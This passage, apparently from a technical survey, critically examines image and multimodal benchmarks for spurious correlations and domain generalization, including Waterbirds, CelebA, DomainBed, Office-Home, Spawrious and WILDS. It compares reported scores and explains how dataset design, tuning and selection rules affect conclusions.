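*ExMap* (2024) describes the 95% share as a distribution that may arise in real data, but the dataset's makers chose that figure and could as easily have chosen 80%. They balanced the test set to measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. If 95% of the test waterbirds had also matched their backgrounds, only about 64 of the 1,284 would have stood on land, and a few lucky guesses would have noticeably changed the score for that group.

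With standard settings, a ResNet50, a common image network, trained with ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3% but scored 60.0% on its worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but hadn't learned to recognize new images of the same kind. GroupDRO had the same problem with standard settings and reached 76.9% on its worst group. This rose to 86.0% when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network could fit every image.

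### CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues also tested the same methods on CelebA, where the correlation between hair colour and gender was already in the data. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

In CelebA, gender predicts hair color only weakly. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the best guess for both. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background nearly determines the label. Even so, ERM's accuracy on CelebA was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on blond men, its worst group.

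Because nobody constructed these images, researchers can't add more images of blond men the way they can paste more ducks onto forest backgrounds. The test set has 180 blond men, so each one accounts for more than half a percentage point of worst-group accuracy.

### The score of a background-only classifier

The group sizes give exact scores for a classifier that reads only the background. On data like the Waterbirds training set, its accuracy is

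$$\frac{3498 + 1057}{4795} \approx 95\%.$$

On the balanced test set, it is

$$\frac{2255 + 642}{5794} = 50\%.$$

Its worst-group accuracy is 0% on either set.

A classifier that always predicts "landbird" scores 77.8% on the balanced test set, because that set still contains far more landbirds than waterbirds. Average accuracy therefore ranks a classifier that ignores the image well above one that uses only the background. Worst-group accuracy is 0% for both.

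Papers on Waterbirds often report another average. Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy in each test group and weighted the groups by their share of the training set. The background-only classifier scores 95% by this measure, even though it gets half the test images wrong. Readers therefore need to know which average a paper means by "average test accuracy" on Waterbirds.

### Retraining the last layer

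A network can ignore a feature because it never learned to detect it, or because its last layer gives the feature too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using deep feature reweighting (DFR), which did so well on Waterbirds in Yang and colleagues' tests. They trained a network with ERM, then replaced only the last layer, training the new one on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. For Waterbirds, the retraining needed only about 500 images.

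Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each, since the new layer no longer relied on a correlation that usually helps. In another test, the network was trained on Waterbirds without any images whose bird and background were mismatched. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%, which rose to 89.9% with a new last layer trained on balanced data. The network had learned to detect birds even though the background alone was enough to classify its training images.

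This did not work for every stacked dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues also stacked the digits 0 and 1 on other digits (7 and 9) and on pictures of clothes. With a perfect correlation, a new last layer recovered the core feature well on both. As a control, they trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted a last layer to the complete images. This control reached 92.5% with digits below, 92.1% with clothes and 61.4% with vehicles. Networks trained on the complete images clearly beat the control only with digits below, where they reached 99%. With vehicles, they did about as well as the control, which had never seen a car or truck during its main training. The network therefore seems to have learned very little about the vehicles on MNIST-CIFAR at 100%, and reweighting its features cannot recover much.

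DFR also has an advantage over a method that sees only the training set, because it draws its balanced images from the Waterbirds validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the training set instead, DFR still reached 90.2%, so the extra counterexamples explain only a small part of the gain.

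### What control makes possible

Researchers who construct an image can also separate its parts. Kirichenko and colleagues saved the Waterbirds birds and backgrounds separately and also tested their networks on the same birds against plain grey. They trained the networks with three strengths of correlation between bird type and background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images with a matching background | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
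|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The birds are identical in both tests, so the background must cause the difference. Zech and colleagues could not run such a test because nobody can remove the signs of the hospital from an X-ray. The networks also processed the bird and the background almost independently. Their score for a whole image was close to the sum of their scores for each part alone.

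A worst-group accuracy near 74% on Waterbirds does not prove on its own that a model learned the shortcut, although such results are often read that way. In the same experiment, a network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned the injected correlation, yet it scored 75.2% on the normal test images, about the same as the 73.8% of the network trained with the correlation. Backgrounds can apparently also hurt a network because they are unfamiliar or cluttered. Comparing the network trained with the correlation to the one trained on balanced backgrounds gives better evidence, because both had seen such scenes.

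Adjustable strength is the other advantage. On their five-class Colored MNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Training digits with the colour of their class | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

ERM scored 94.5% without any correlation. Its score fell 25 points when the correlation rose from 90% to 95%, so a paper that reports results at only one strength doesn't show how sharply the score can change with strength.

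Changing the strength of the correlation can also reverse a comparison between methods. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour, so that they could calculate what each method would learn. In one case, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. When the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test, a simplified form of IRM does worse than ERM. ERM has an easier task here because shape now predicts the label better than colour does in the training data. IRM's large lead in the original experiment thus depends on numbers that its designers chose, which testing on a fixed collection of photographs could not have revealed.

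### A perfect correlation leaves the task undetermined

In the MNIST-CIFAR training set, the digit (zero or one) and the vehicle (car or truck) match the labels equally well. The dataset's makers intended the label to refer to the vehicle, but the training data does not show this. A network that uses the digit therefore fits the training data correctly, and its worst-group accuracy is 0% because accuracy is scored on the vehicle.

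Waterbirds illustrates this objection. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to predict the background and the bird became the spurious feature. Once they removed all training images in which the bird and background didn't match, the two tasks had the same training images and labels. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for predicting the bird and 36.1% for predicting the background.

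On a mismatched image, the two tasks have opposite correct answers. If a network gets a share $a$ of the waterbirds on land right in the bird task, it gets $1 - a$ of them right in the background task. Unless a method receives further information, any gain on one test means an equal loss on the other, and a high score shows only that the method's built-in preferences happen to match the tester's choice of task.

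Counterexamples supply that information. The Waterbirds training set has 240 of them, so its 95% correlation makes a fairer test than a perfect one. The balanced images that DFR uses also supply it, and unlabelled test images can help too, as they did for D-BAT. When a method does well on MNIST-CIFAR with a 100% correlation, readers should check which of these it used.

Shah and colleagues wanted to know which feature a network relies on when either would suffice. A perfect correlation is still suitable for that question because it makes both features equally predictive, but it is a poor design for ranking methods by robustness.

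### Known shortcuts, pasted birds and high scores

Someone who tests a method on Waterbirds knows that the background is the problem and can give the method labels for it, but a hospital may not know what shortcuts its data contain. In the X-rays, the metal token was one clue among many. Sagawa and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on CelebA by giving GroupDRO the label "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. Imperfect labels can therefore still help, but lipstick is a close substitute for gender, so the result is of little use to someone who has no idea what the shortcut is.

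Pasting the birds onto backgrounds may also leave them with sharp edges and lighting that doesn't match the scene. All four groups contain such birds, so a network can't use these flaws to predict the label. But sharp edges could help it find the bird, and a method could then do better on Waterbirds than on real photographs. This is a plausible concern rather than a measured effect. The narrow range of scenes is easier to establish, since only two kinds of forest represent all land.

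Waterbirds scores also depend heavily on pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer to balanced data, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds. It scored 88.7% on the worst group. A network that started from random weights reached only 53.9% after normal training and DFR. Much of a good Waterbirds score may therefore come from ImageNet's photographs of birds and other subjects. On CelebA, by contrast, networks that started from random weights reached 85.0%.

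DFR's 92.9%, among the best scores on Waterbirds, is already slightly above the 91.9% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds, so further gains are unlikely to come from removing the shortcut.

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies widely, even with the same type of network pretrained on ImageNet. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it was 6.7% after a single pass through the data and 60.0% with standard settings. Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% in their main comparison, but 24.1% when they increased the penalty on large weights. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tuned the settings for worst-group accuracy and got 80.1%. Readers can learn little from a claimed 20-point gain over ERM unless they know how carefully the researchers tuned ERM.

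Researchers still use the old datasets despite these weaknesses. *eXplaining to Learn* (2026) includes experiments on them, and *AIM* (2025) tests its method on Waterbirds with correlations of 95% and 100%.

### Spawrious

Several teams have built replacements that keep control over the correlation and remove some of the faults. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) object that Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes, so a model is often right by chance, and that Colored MNIST is too simple to resemble real backgrounds. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six places, such as a beach, a jungle or snow. A captioning program then described each picture, and they discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog". Generating whole pictures avoids cut-out edges, though the generator may leave traces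 of its own.

Spawrious correlates breed with background in two ways. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of the pictures in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures have a background common to all breeds. In the test, each breed appears on a background that was paired with another breed in training. In the many-to-many version, each of two pairs of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds, and the two pairs swap backgrounds in the test.

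Every method scored 98% to 99% on ID data. The table gives OOD accuracy for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50.

| Version | ERM | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1 | 67.8 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7 | 68.9 |

This benchmark clearly leaves more room for improvement than Waterbirds. Its difficulty labels are rough, since Lynch and colleagues based them on ERM's results, and the "hard" many-to-many version is easier for this ERM than the "medium" one. The ranking of methods also depends on the network. The method with the best average on the smaller ResNet18 was almost level with ERM when both used ResNet50.

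The many-to-many version also reintroduces the problem of a perfect correlation, because no background appears with the wrong pair of breeds in the training data. A model could use the background to identify the pair and the dog's appearance to choose between the two breeds, and this rule would fit the training data.

### SpuCo and multiple shortcuts

Joshi and colleagues made two datasets with more classes and groups. SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. They created the correlation without pasting images together, by selecting 20 photographs with typical backgrounds for every one with an unusual background. SpuCoSun reverses the usual roles by making the scene the core feature and an object in it the spurious feature. For example, most residential scenes contain fruit or vegetables made by an image generator.

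They also tested UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which has more than one shortcut. Within a class, 90.25% of the training images belong to the majority group, two other groups have 4.75% each, and the smallest has 0.25%. Two independent shortcuts that each match the class 95% of the time would produce exactly these shares, since $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ and $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Unlike Waterbirds, UrbanCars can show whether a method that stops using one shortcut still relies on the other.

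The table compares ERM with the method that had the highest worst-group accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | ERM, worst group | Best method, worst group | Same method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 96.2 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8 | 84.3 | 92.2 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0 | 70.1 | 78.7 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 79.1 |

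Joshi and colleagues conclude that methods perform worse as the number of groups grows. Their results are consistent with this, but they acknowledge that they could not change the number of groups or classes without changing other properties of the data. They also used a differently pretrained network for their own two datasets, to avoid testing a network on images it had seen in pretraining.

Their comparison of two versions of SpuCoSun is better controlled, because the images differ only in the spurious object. In one version, each class has a single kind of object, such as watermelons, which a network learns early in training. In the other, each class has three kinds, such as pumpkins, watermelons and broccoli, which take longer to learn. The difference matters for methods that have no group labels and infer the groups from what a network learns first. Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives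 extra weight to examples that a first network gets wrong, fell from 63.5% with the quickly learned object to 55.8% with the slowly learned one. Of two other such methods, SPARE fell from 66.3% to 62.2% and EIIL rose slightly from 64.4% to 65.9%. Networks learn the background in Waterbirds very early, so a good Waterbirds score for JTT or SPARE is little evidence of how well the method handles shortcuts that take longer to learn.

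## Multi-domain image collections: Office-Home, PACS and DomainBed

The domains in a multi-domain collection differ in many ways at once, and nobody sets the strength of a correlation, so a drop in accuracy is harder to explain than on Waterbirds. Five of these collections appear often in papers on domain generalization.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | about 15,500 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs |
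| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | about 10,700 | 5 | Photographs from four older collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) |
| DomainNet | about 587,000 | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles, photographs, sketches |
| Terra Incognita | over 24,000 | 10 | Wildlife photographs from four camera locations |

Scores on different collections are not comparable. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 14% on PACS and 1.5% on Office-Home. Office-Home also has only about 60 images per class in each style.

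On Office-Home, the usual protocol holds out each of the four styles in turn, trains on the other three and averages the four accuracies. In a 2020 comparison, ERM scored 62.7% on art, 53.4% on clip art, 76.5% on product pictures and 77.3% on real-world photographs, for an average of 67.5%. Papers usually report only the average.

### DomainBed and its three selection rules

That comparison came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who suspected that papers were comparing methods under unequal conditions. They wrote DomainBed, software that trains every method with the same networks, data and tuning budget. Its first release had nine methods, including ERM, and seven datasets: the five collections above, Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, in which each domain shows digits turned by a different angle.

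For each method and each held-out domain, the procedure was as follows:

1. Split the images of every domain into 80% and 20%.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and train a network with each on the larger parts of the training domains.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks, using only the smaller parts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the larger part of the held-out domain.
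5. Repeat the entire study twice more with new settings, splits and starting weights.

This required training 45,900 networks. Because of the last step, the error bars include chance variation from the hyperparameter search, which many papers leave out.

The third step needs a rule for choosing a network, and DomainBed offers three:

- **Training-domain validation** takes the network with the highest accuracy on the spare images from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
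- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and averages the accuracy on the omitted domains. It then retrains the winning settings on all the training domains. It assumes that every domain, including the test domain, is a random draw from one population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, takes the network with the highest accuracy on spare images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, because it requires labelled data from the test domain. They limited it to 20 looks, one per combination of settings.

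The choice of selection rule can matter more than the choice of method. On the Colored MNIST domain with reversed colours, IRM scored 10.1% with training-domain validation and 65.2% with oracle selection, while ERM scored 10.0% and 30.0%. IRM's oracle score is close to the 66.9% in the original IRM paper, so how Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings matters to anyone citing that number. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that papers must label oracle results as such.

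They also found that training-domain validation gave better results than cross-validation, but this finding depends largely on one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST. ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets with training-domain validation and 63.8% with cross-validation, and Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the difference. That dataset has three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for cross-validation leaves only one for training.

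### ERM matched the specialized methods

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

CORAL makes the averages and covariances of a network's features match across domains. Under every rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, including Office-Home, where the previous best was 65.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier methods, which might also improve with these changes.

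An average over seven datasets can hide larger differences on individual datasets. With training-domain validation, Mixup, which blends pairs of images from different domains, scored 1.5 points higher than ERM on Office-Home, while GroupDRO scored 7.5 points lower than ERM on DomainNet.

DomainBed's Office-Home results changed when the same team completely reran the experiments. In the 2020 version, ERM scored 67.5% and CORAL 68.6%. In the 2021 version, as reprinted in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026), ERM scored 66.5% and CORAL 68.7%. CORAL's lead doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 points, almost entirely because ERM's score fell. A one-point lead on Office-Home is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

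### Office-Home scores in 2025 and 2026

DomainBed's scores are now mainly of historical interest, although papers still use them as baselines. The table shows more recent results on Office-Home. The backbone is the pretrained network that a method starts from.

| Source | Backbone | ERM | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer | 71.1 | 72.6 |
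| Jalaldoust and Bareinboim | ResNet-50, pretrained with AugMix | 66.5 (from 2021) | 69.3 |
| Behnam and Wang | ResNet-18, frozen | 56.5 | 59.6 |

In *High-Rate Mixout*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) randomly replace most of a network's weights with their pretrained values at each training step. With ResNet-50, this did slightly better than combining 18 separately trained networks, which scored 71.8%. It beat ERM by about 1.3 points on average over the five image collections. Most of that lead came from a 5.8-point gain on Terra Incognita, and the method was slightly worse than ERM on VLCS and DomainNet.

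The backbones also rank differently on different collections. With ERM, ViT-S/16 scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 on Office-Home, but on the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita it scored 42.3%, compared with 52.6% for ResNet-50, so choosing between them by Office-Home score would have selected the weaker backbone on Terra Incognita.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim train a classifier against the worst test domains that their causal assumptions allow. Their method scores 69.3%, 2.8 points above ERM, but they copied ERM's score from the 2021 edition instead of rerunning it, and the pretraining may differ. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues obtained 70.5% from ERM alone, also with a ResNet-50.

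In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) report a 3.1-point lead for SaCRL, a method that works out which causal assumption fits the data. They tuned the strength of its penalty using accuracy on the test domain, and ERM has no such penalty to tune. They also kept the backbone frozen so that any difference must come from the training objective. When they trained the whole network on PACS with photographs held out, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. But photographs are the easiest PACS domain for an ImageNet-pretrained network, so it is unclear whether the gains on drawings would also disappear if the whole network were trained.

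ERM's published averages on Office-Home range from 50.4% to 71.1%, including the results of Pagliardini and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues. No method in the table improves on its own baseline by close to that 20.7-point difference. An Office-Home score is therefore informative only when compared with an ERM score from the same backbone, training recipe and selection rule.

### Which real transfer each dataset stands for

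Terra Incognita tests models on images from a held-out camera. A wildlife agency faces the same problem when it puts up a camera at a new site and needs a model to recognize animals against a background that was not in the training data. The average can still mislead, because better models do worse on some subsets of the images.

VLCS represents a shift between photo collections, as when a company trains a model on public datasets and then uses it to sort customers' pictures. ERM scored 97.6% with Caltech101 held out and 63.3% with LabelMe held out. The collections may also differ in how their makers chose and labelled the objects, so labelling could explain part of a drop.

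Office-Home contains one commercially plausible transfer. A shop might train a model on catalogue pictures and then use it to recognize the same products in customers' photographs. But the standard protocol doesn't isolate this case, because it also trains the model on art and clip art.

The kind of shift in the transfer to clip art is harder to identify, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether such tests are realistic. They write that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a small set of them. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as better tests. The same objection applies to most of DomainNet and to PACS, even though PACS has mostly the same kind of shift as Terra Incognita.

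### Does a change of style test whether a model uses shape?

Defenders of the style collections can argue that the test need not resemble a real task. A photograph and a line drawing of a giraffe share an outline but very little colour or texture. A model that recognizes both must have learned the giraffe's shape, which should also help when the lighting or camera changes. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim likewise describe shape in PACS as a core feature, and texture and rendering style as spurious features.

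Some results fit this view. With a frozen ResNet-18, Behnam and Wang's ERM scored 93.2% on held-out photographs and 37.6% on held-out sketches, so features learned from photographs transfer poorly to line drawings. DomainBed's ERM, which trained a whole ResNet-50 on photographs, paintings and cartoons, scored 79.1% on sketches. Training on those three styles may have made the network rely more on shape, but the network was also larger.

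SagNet allows a sharper check, because its designers built it to favour shape over texture. If held-out sketches test the use of shape, SagNet should gain most on them. These are the scores from DomainBed's 2021 edition:

| Held-out domain | ERM | SagNet |
|---|---|---|
| PACS: art paintings | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| PACS: cartoons | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| PACS: photographs | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| PACS: sketches | 79.3 | 80.0 |
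| Office-Home: art | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Office-Home: clip art | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| Office-Home: product pictures | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Office-Home: real-world photographs | 76.6 | 78.3 |

SagNet's gain on sketches is 0.7 points, less than ERM's standard error of 1.0. Its largest gain is on paintings, which have plenty of texture. The gain on clip art fits the defence better, but SagNet also gained 1.7 points on ordinary photographs. These results support the defence weakly at best, but they don't refute it, since SagNet may fail to make networks use shape. A direct test would need pictures with the outline of one class and the texture of another.

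Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also point out that the same silhouette can suggest one category in a sketch and another in a photograph. The relation between shape and label then changes with the style, so even a model that relied entirely on shape would make mistakes.

A model can also do well on a supposedly new style because it saw that style during pretraining. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the vision-language model CLIP on HAC, a set of video clips in which humans, animals or cartoon figures perform seven actions. The largest version of CLIP scored 91.1% without any training on HAC, while the best method that was trained on two kinds of actor and tested on the third scored 71.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute CLIP's result to its pretraining on web data, which cover such styles well. On videos of kitchen work, the same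 model scored 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ERM trained on other kitchens. A model that handles a change of style may therefore still do poorly on another task, though the kitchen actions are also harder to tell apart.

### The 2026 study of multimodal methods

Dong and colleagues mostly study models trained for domain generalization on several kinds of input at once, such as video and sound. Papers in this area had reported steady gains, but they used different datasets, inputs and tuning, so Dong and colleagues built MMDG-Bench, a counterpart to DomainBed. It covers nine methods, six datasets and 95 transfers between domains, for which they trained 7,402 networks. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, selected the best settings by training-domain validation, and retrained with those settings from two more random starts.

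The table shows average accuracy on held-out domains. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target domain, which indicates how much room for improvement remains.

| Data and held-out domain | Inputs | ERM | Best method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens: a kitchen | Video, audio | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| HAC: a kind of actor | Video, audio | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
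| HUST Motor: an operating condition | Vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Three sentiment datasets: one of the datasets | Video, audio, text | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

Specialized methods gain little over ERM on HAC and the sentiment data, but they gain 5.1 points on the kitchen data and 8.3 on the motor data, so Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are only marginal is too broad. The results better support their finding that no method is best in every setting. MBCD did best on the kitchen data with video and audio but worst on the motor data, where it fell below ERM.

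They also stress the large gap to models trained on the target domain, which is 22 points on HAC. The gap varies a lot within a dataset, however. For one of the three kitchens it was 0.8 points, with MBCD scoring 59.4% and the model trained on that kitchen scoring 60.2%.

Adding audio to video and optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves) improved eight of the nine methods on kitchens but only five on HAC.

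The methods ranked differently when inputs were damaged or missing. On HAC, blurring the video lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points and removing it lowered accuracy by 37 to 44, while removing the sound lowered it by at most 3.2. SimMMDG ranked second on clean data but seventh under corruption, while MOOSA kept or gained first place. CMRF had competitive accuracy, but its confidence scores were the worst of all nine methods at separating correct answers from errors. Accuracy alone does not show this weakness, which matters to a hospital or factory that uses confidence scores to decide when a person should check a result.

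### Why four domains are few

An Office-Home average describes four particular transfers. Suppose that someone wants to draw a conclusion about new styles in general, and that the tested styles are random draws from a population of styles. If accuracy varies between styles with variance $\tau^2$, and the result on a single image has variance $\sigma^2$, then the average over $m$ styles with $n$ test images each has variance

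$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}.$$

Adding more images per style makes each style's score more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on only four styles. ERM's four Office-Home scores in DomainBed have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, which gives their average a standard error of about 5.8. The published standard error is only 0.5 because it covers only repeated runs on the same four styles. The 5.8 figure is a rough guide, since the styles aren't a random sample and each score comes from a different set of training styles.

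Differences between methods can vary less than their scores, but they may still not hold for other styles. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method beats ERM by 2.1 to 3.5 points on every Office-Home style, but on PACS, which also consists of photographs, paintings and drawings, it trails ERM by 0.9 points on average.

The number of domains also limits what a method can learn. Take $N$ candidate models and assume unlimited images from each of $m$ randomly drawn training domains. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average error of every candidate on the training domains lies within

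$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its expected error on a new domain. For a single candidate, three domains and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 78 percentage points, which is useless. A margin of 5 points would take about 740 domains, or about 2,100 if there were 1,000 candidates. The formula allows for the worst possible variation between domains, and real networks often do much better than it guarantees. But the number of images doesn't appear in it at all, so a larger collection with the same few domains would not improve the guarantee.

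The multimodal study gives some evidence of this effect. When Dong and colleagues trained ERM on one kitchen, it scored 51.3% on average in the others, and with two training kitchens it scored 59.8%. This 8.5-point gain is larger than the 5.1 points that the best specialized method added to ERM. The second kitchen also supplied more video, so the gain isn't due to variety alone. On the motor data, every method scored below 19% on one of the hardest transfers from a single operating condition. Dong and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement seen with several training domains may come from wider coverage and not from better algorithms.

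When a practical problem resembles one of the held-out domains, that domain's score is more useful than the average. For example, a shop that wants to recognize products in customers' photographs would learn more from the score on Office-Home's real-world images than from a gain on its clip art.

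## Datasets that record shifts met in use: hospitals, cameras and regions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed hospitals and cities as better tests than cartoons, and the datasets in WILDS are closer to that idea. Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS with experts from the fields that use the data, and set three conditions for each dataset. A model with standard training had to do much worse under the shift. The split and the metric had to match a real use. The training data had to come from several labelled domains, so that a method could learn what varies between them.

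### Camelyon17: a new hospital

Each input in Camelyon17 is a square patch, 96 pixels wide, from a microscope slide of a lymph node. The label records whether the central 32-pixel square of the patch contains any tumour. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists had outlined the tumours on these slides.

| Part | Patches | Source | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
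| Training | 302,436 | 30 slides from three hospitals | – |
| ID validation | 33,560 | The same 30 slides | 93.2 |
| OOD validation | 34,904 | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 84.9 |
| OOD test | 85,054 | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 70.3 |

The official drop in accuracy is 22.9 points, from 93.2% to 70.3%, but its size depends heavily on which hospital is used for testing. Koh and colleagues chose the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive. On the fourth hospital the drop is only 8.3 points, though this slightly understates it because they stopped training when accuracy there was highest.

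Test accuracy also varies with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten training runs that differed only in seed. Even the average of ten runs therefore has a standard error of about 2 points. Because of this variation, Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on this dataset, rather than the three they ask for on most others. If two methods both vary this much, a lead of less than about 6 points between their ten-run averages is weak evidence that one is better.

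Laboratories stain their slides differently, and earlier work identified staining as the main difference between these hospitals' slides. Camelyon17 therefore largely tests robustness to differences in colour. It does not test robustness to changes in how common the disease is, because Koh and colleagues gave every part of the dataset equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Real slides are usually far from balanced, and a large difference in disease rates misled the pneumonia classifier.

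### iWildCam: new camera sites

Ecologists leave cameras in the wild that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. In iWildCam, the input is one such photograph and the label is one of 182 classes, including "empty", which accounts for about a third of the pictures. Koh and colleagues randomly split 323 cameras into 243 for training (129,809 images), 32 for OOD validation and 48 for testing (42,791 images). A separate ID test set contains pictures that the training cameras took on other days.

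The metric is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's detections that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of the animals that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species equally, so a rare ocelot counts as much as a common turkey. ERM's macro F1 was 47.0 at the training cameras and 31.0 at new ones, while its average accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. An agency that looks for endangered species would therefore see a much larger loss in performance at a new site than one that counts common animals. Some of the drop in macro F1 may occur because the average covers only the species present in each test, and the two tests contain different rare species.

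The split is also easier than a real installation in one respect, because Koh and colleagues removed test images of any species missing from the training data. A new site may well have animals that the model has never seen.

### FMoW: later years in five regions

FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, consists of satellite images with 62 categories of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013, and the test set has 22,108 images from 2016 onwards, at other locations. Only the years are new, since all five world regions occur in both sets. The official metric is accuracy in the worst region. (A separate, time-ordered version of FMoW follows the change year by year.)

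| ERM accuracy | Asia | Europe | Africa | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images before 2013 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 69.9 |
| Images from 2016 on | 55.4 | 55.6 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 59.1 |

Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the older images to 53.0% on the later ones, and worst-region accuracy fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. The 26.0-point drop in worst-region accuracy compares different regions, because Africa, the worst region on the later images, was among the best on the older ones. Africa's own accuracy fell by 36.8 points. Comparing regions on the older images alone would not have revealed this problem.

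Nobody knows exactly why this happened. A shortage of African training images can't be the whole explanation, since Oceania also has few and lost 10.8 points. Africa's mix of land uses differs from that of other regions, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. Koh and colleagues suspect that the continent also changed more over the period. They checked whether a new satellite sensor, in use from 2014, was responsible, but accuracy declined gradually, not suddenly.

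### Separating the shift from a harder test

A lower score on new data doesn't prove that the shift caused the drop. One WILDS task is to find wheat heads in pictures of fields, and the heads are harder to tell apart where wheat grows densely. If the test fields are denser than the training fields, even a model trained on the test region would score lower there.

Koh and colleagues therefore argue that the reference score should come from a model trained on data from the target distribution and evaluated on the same test data. Training only on target data would be ideal, but there is rarely enough of it, so in practice they use a model trained on a mixture of source and target data.

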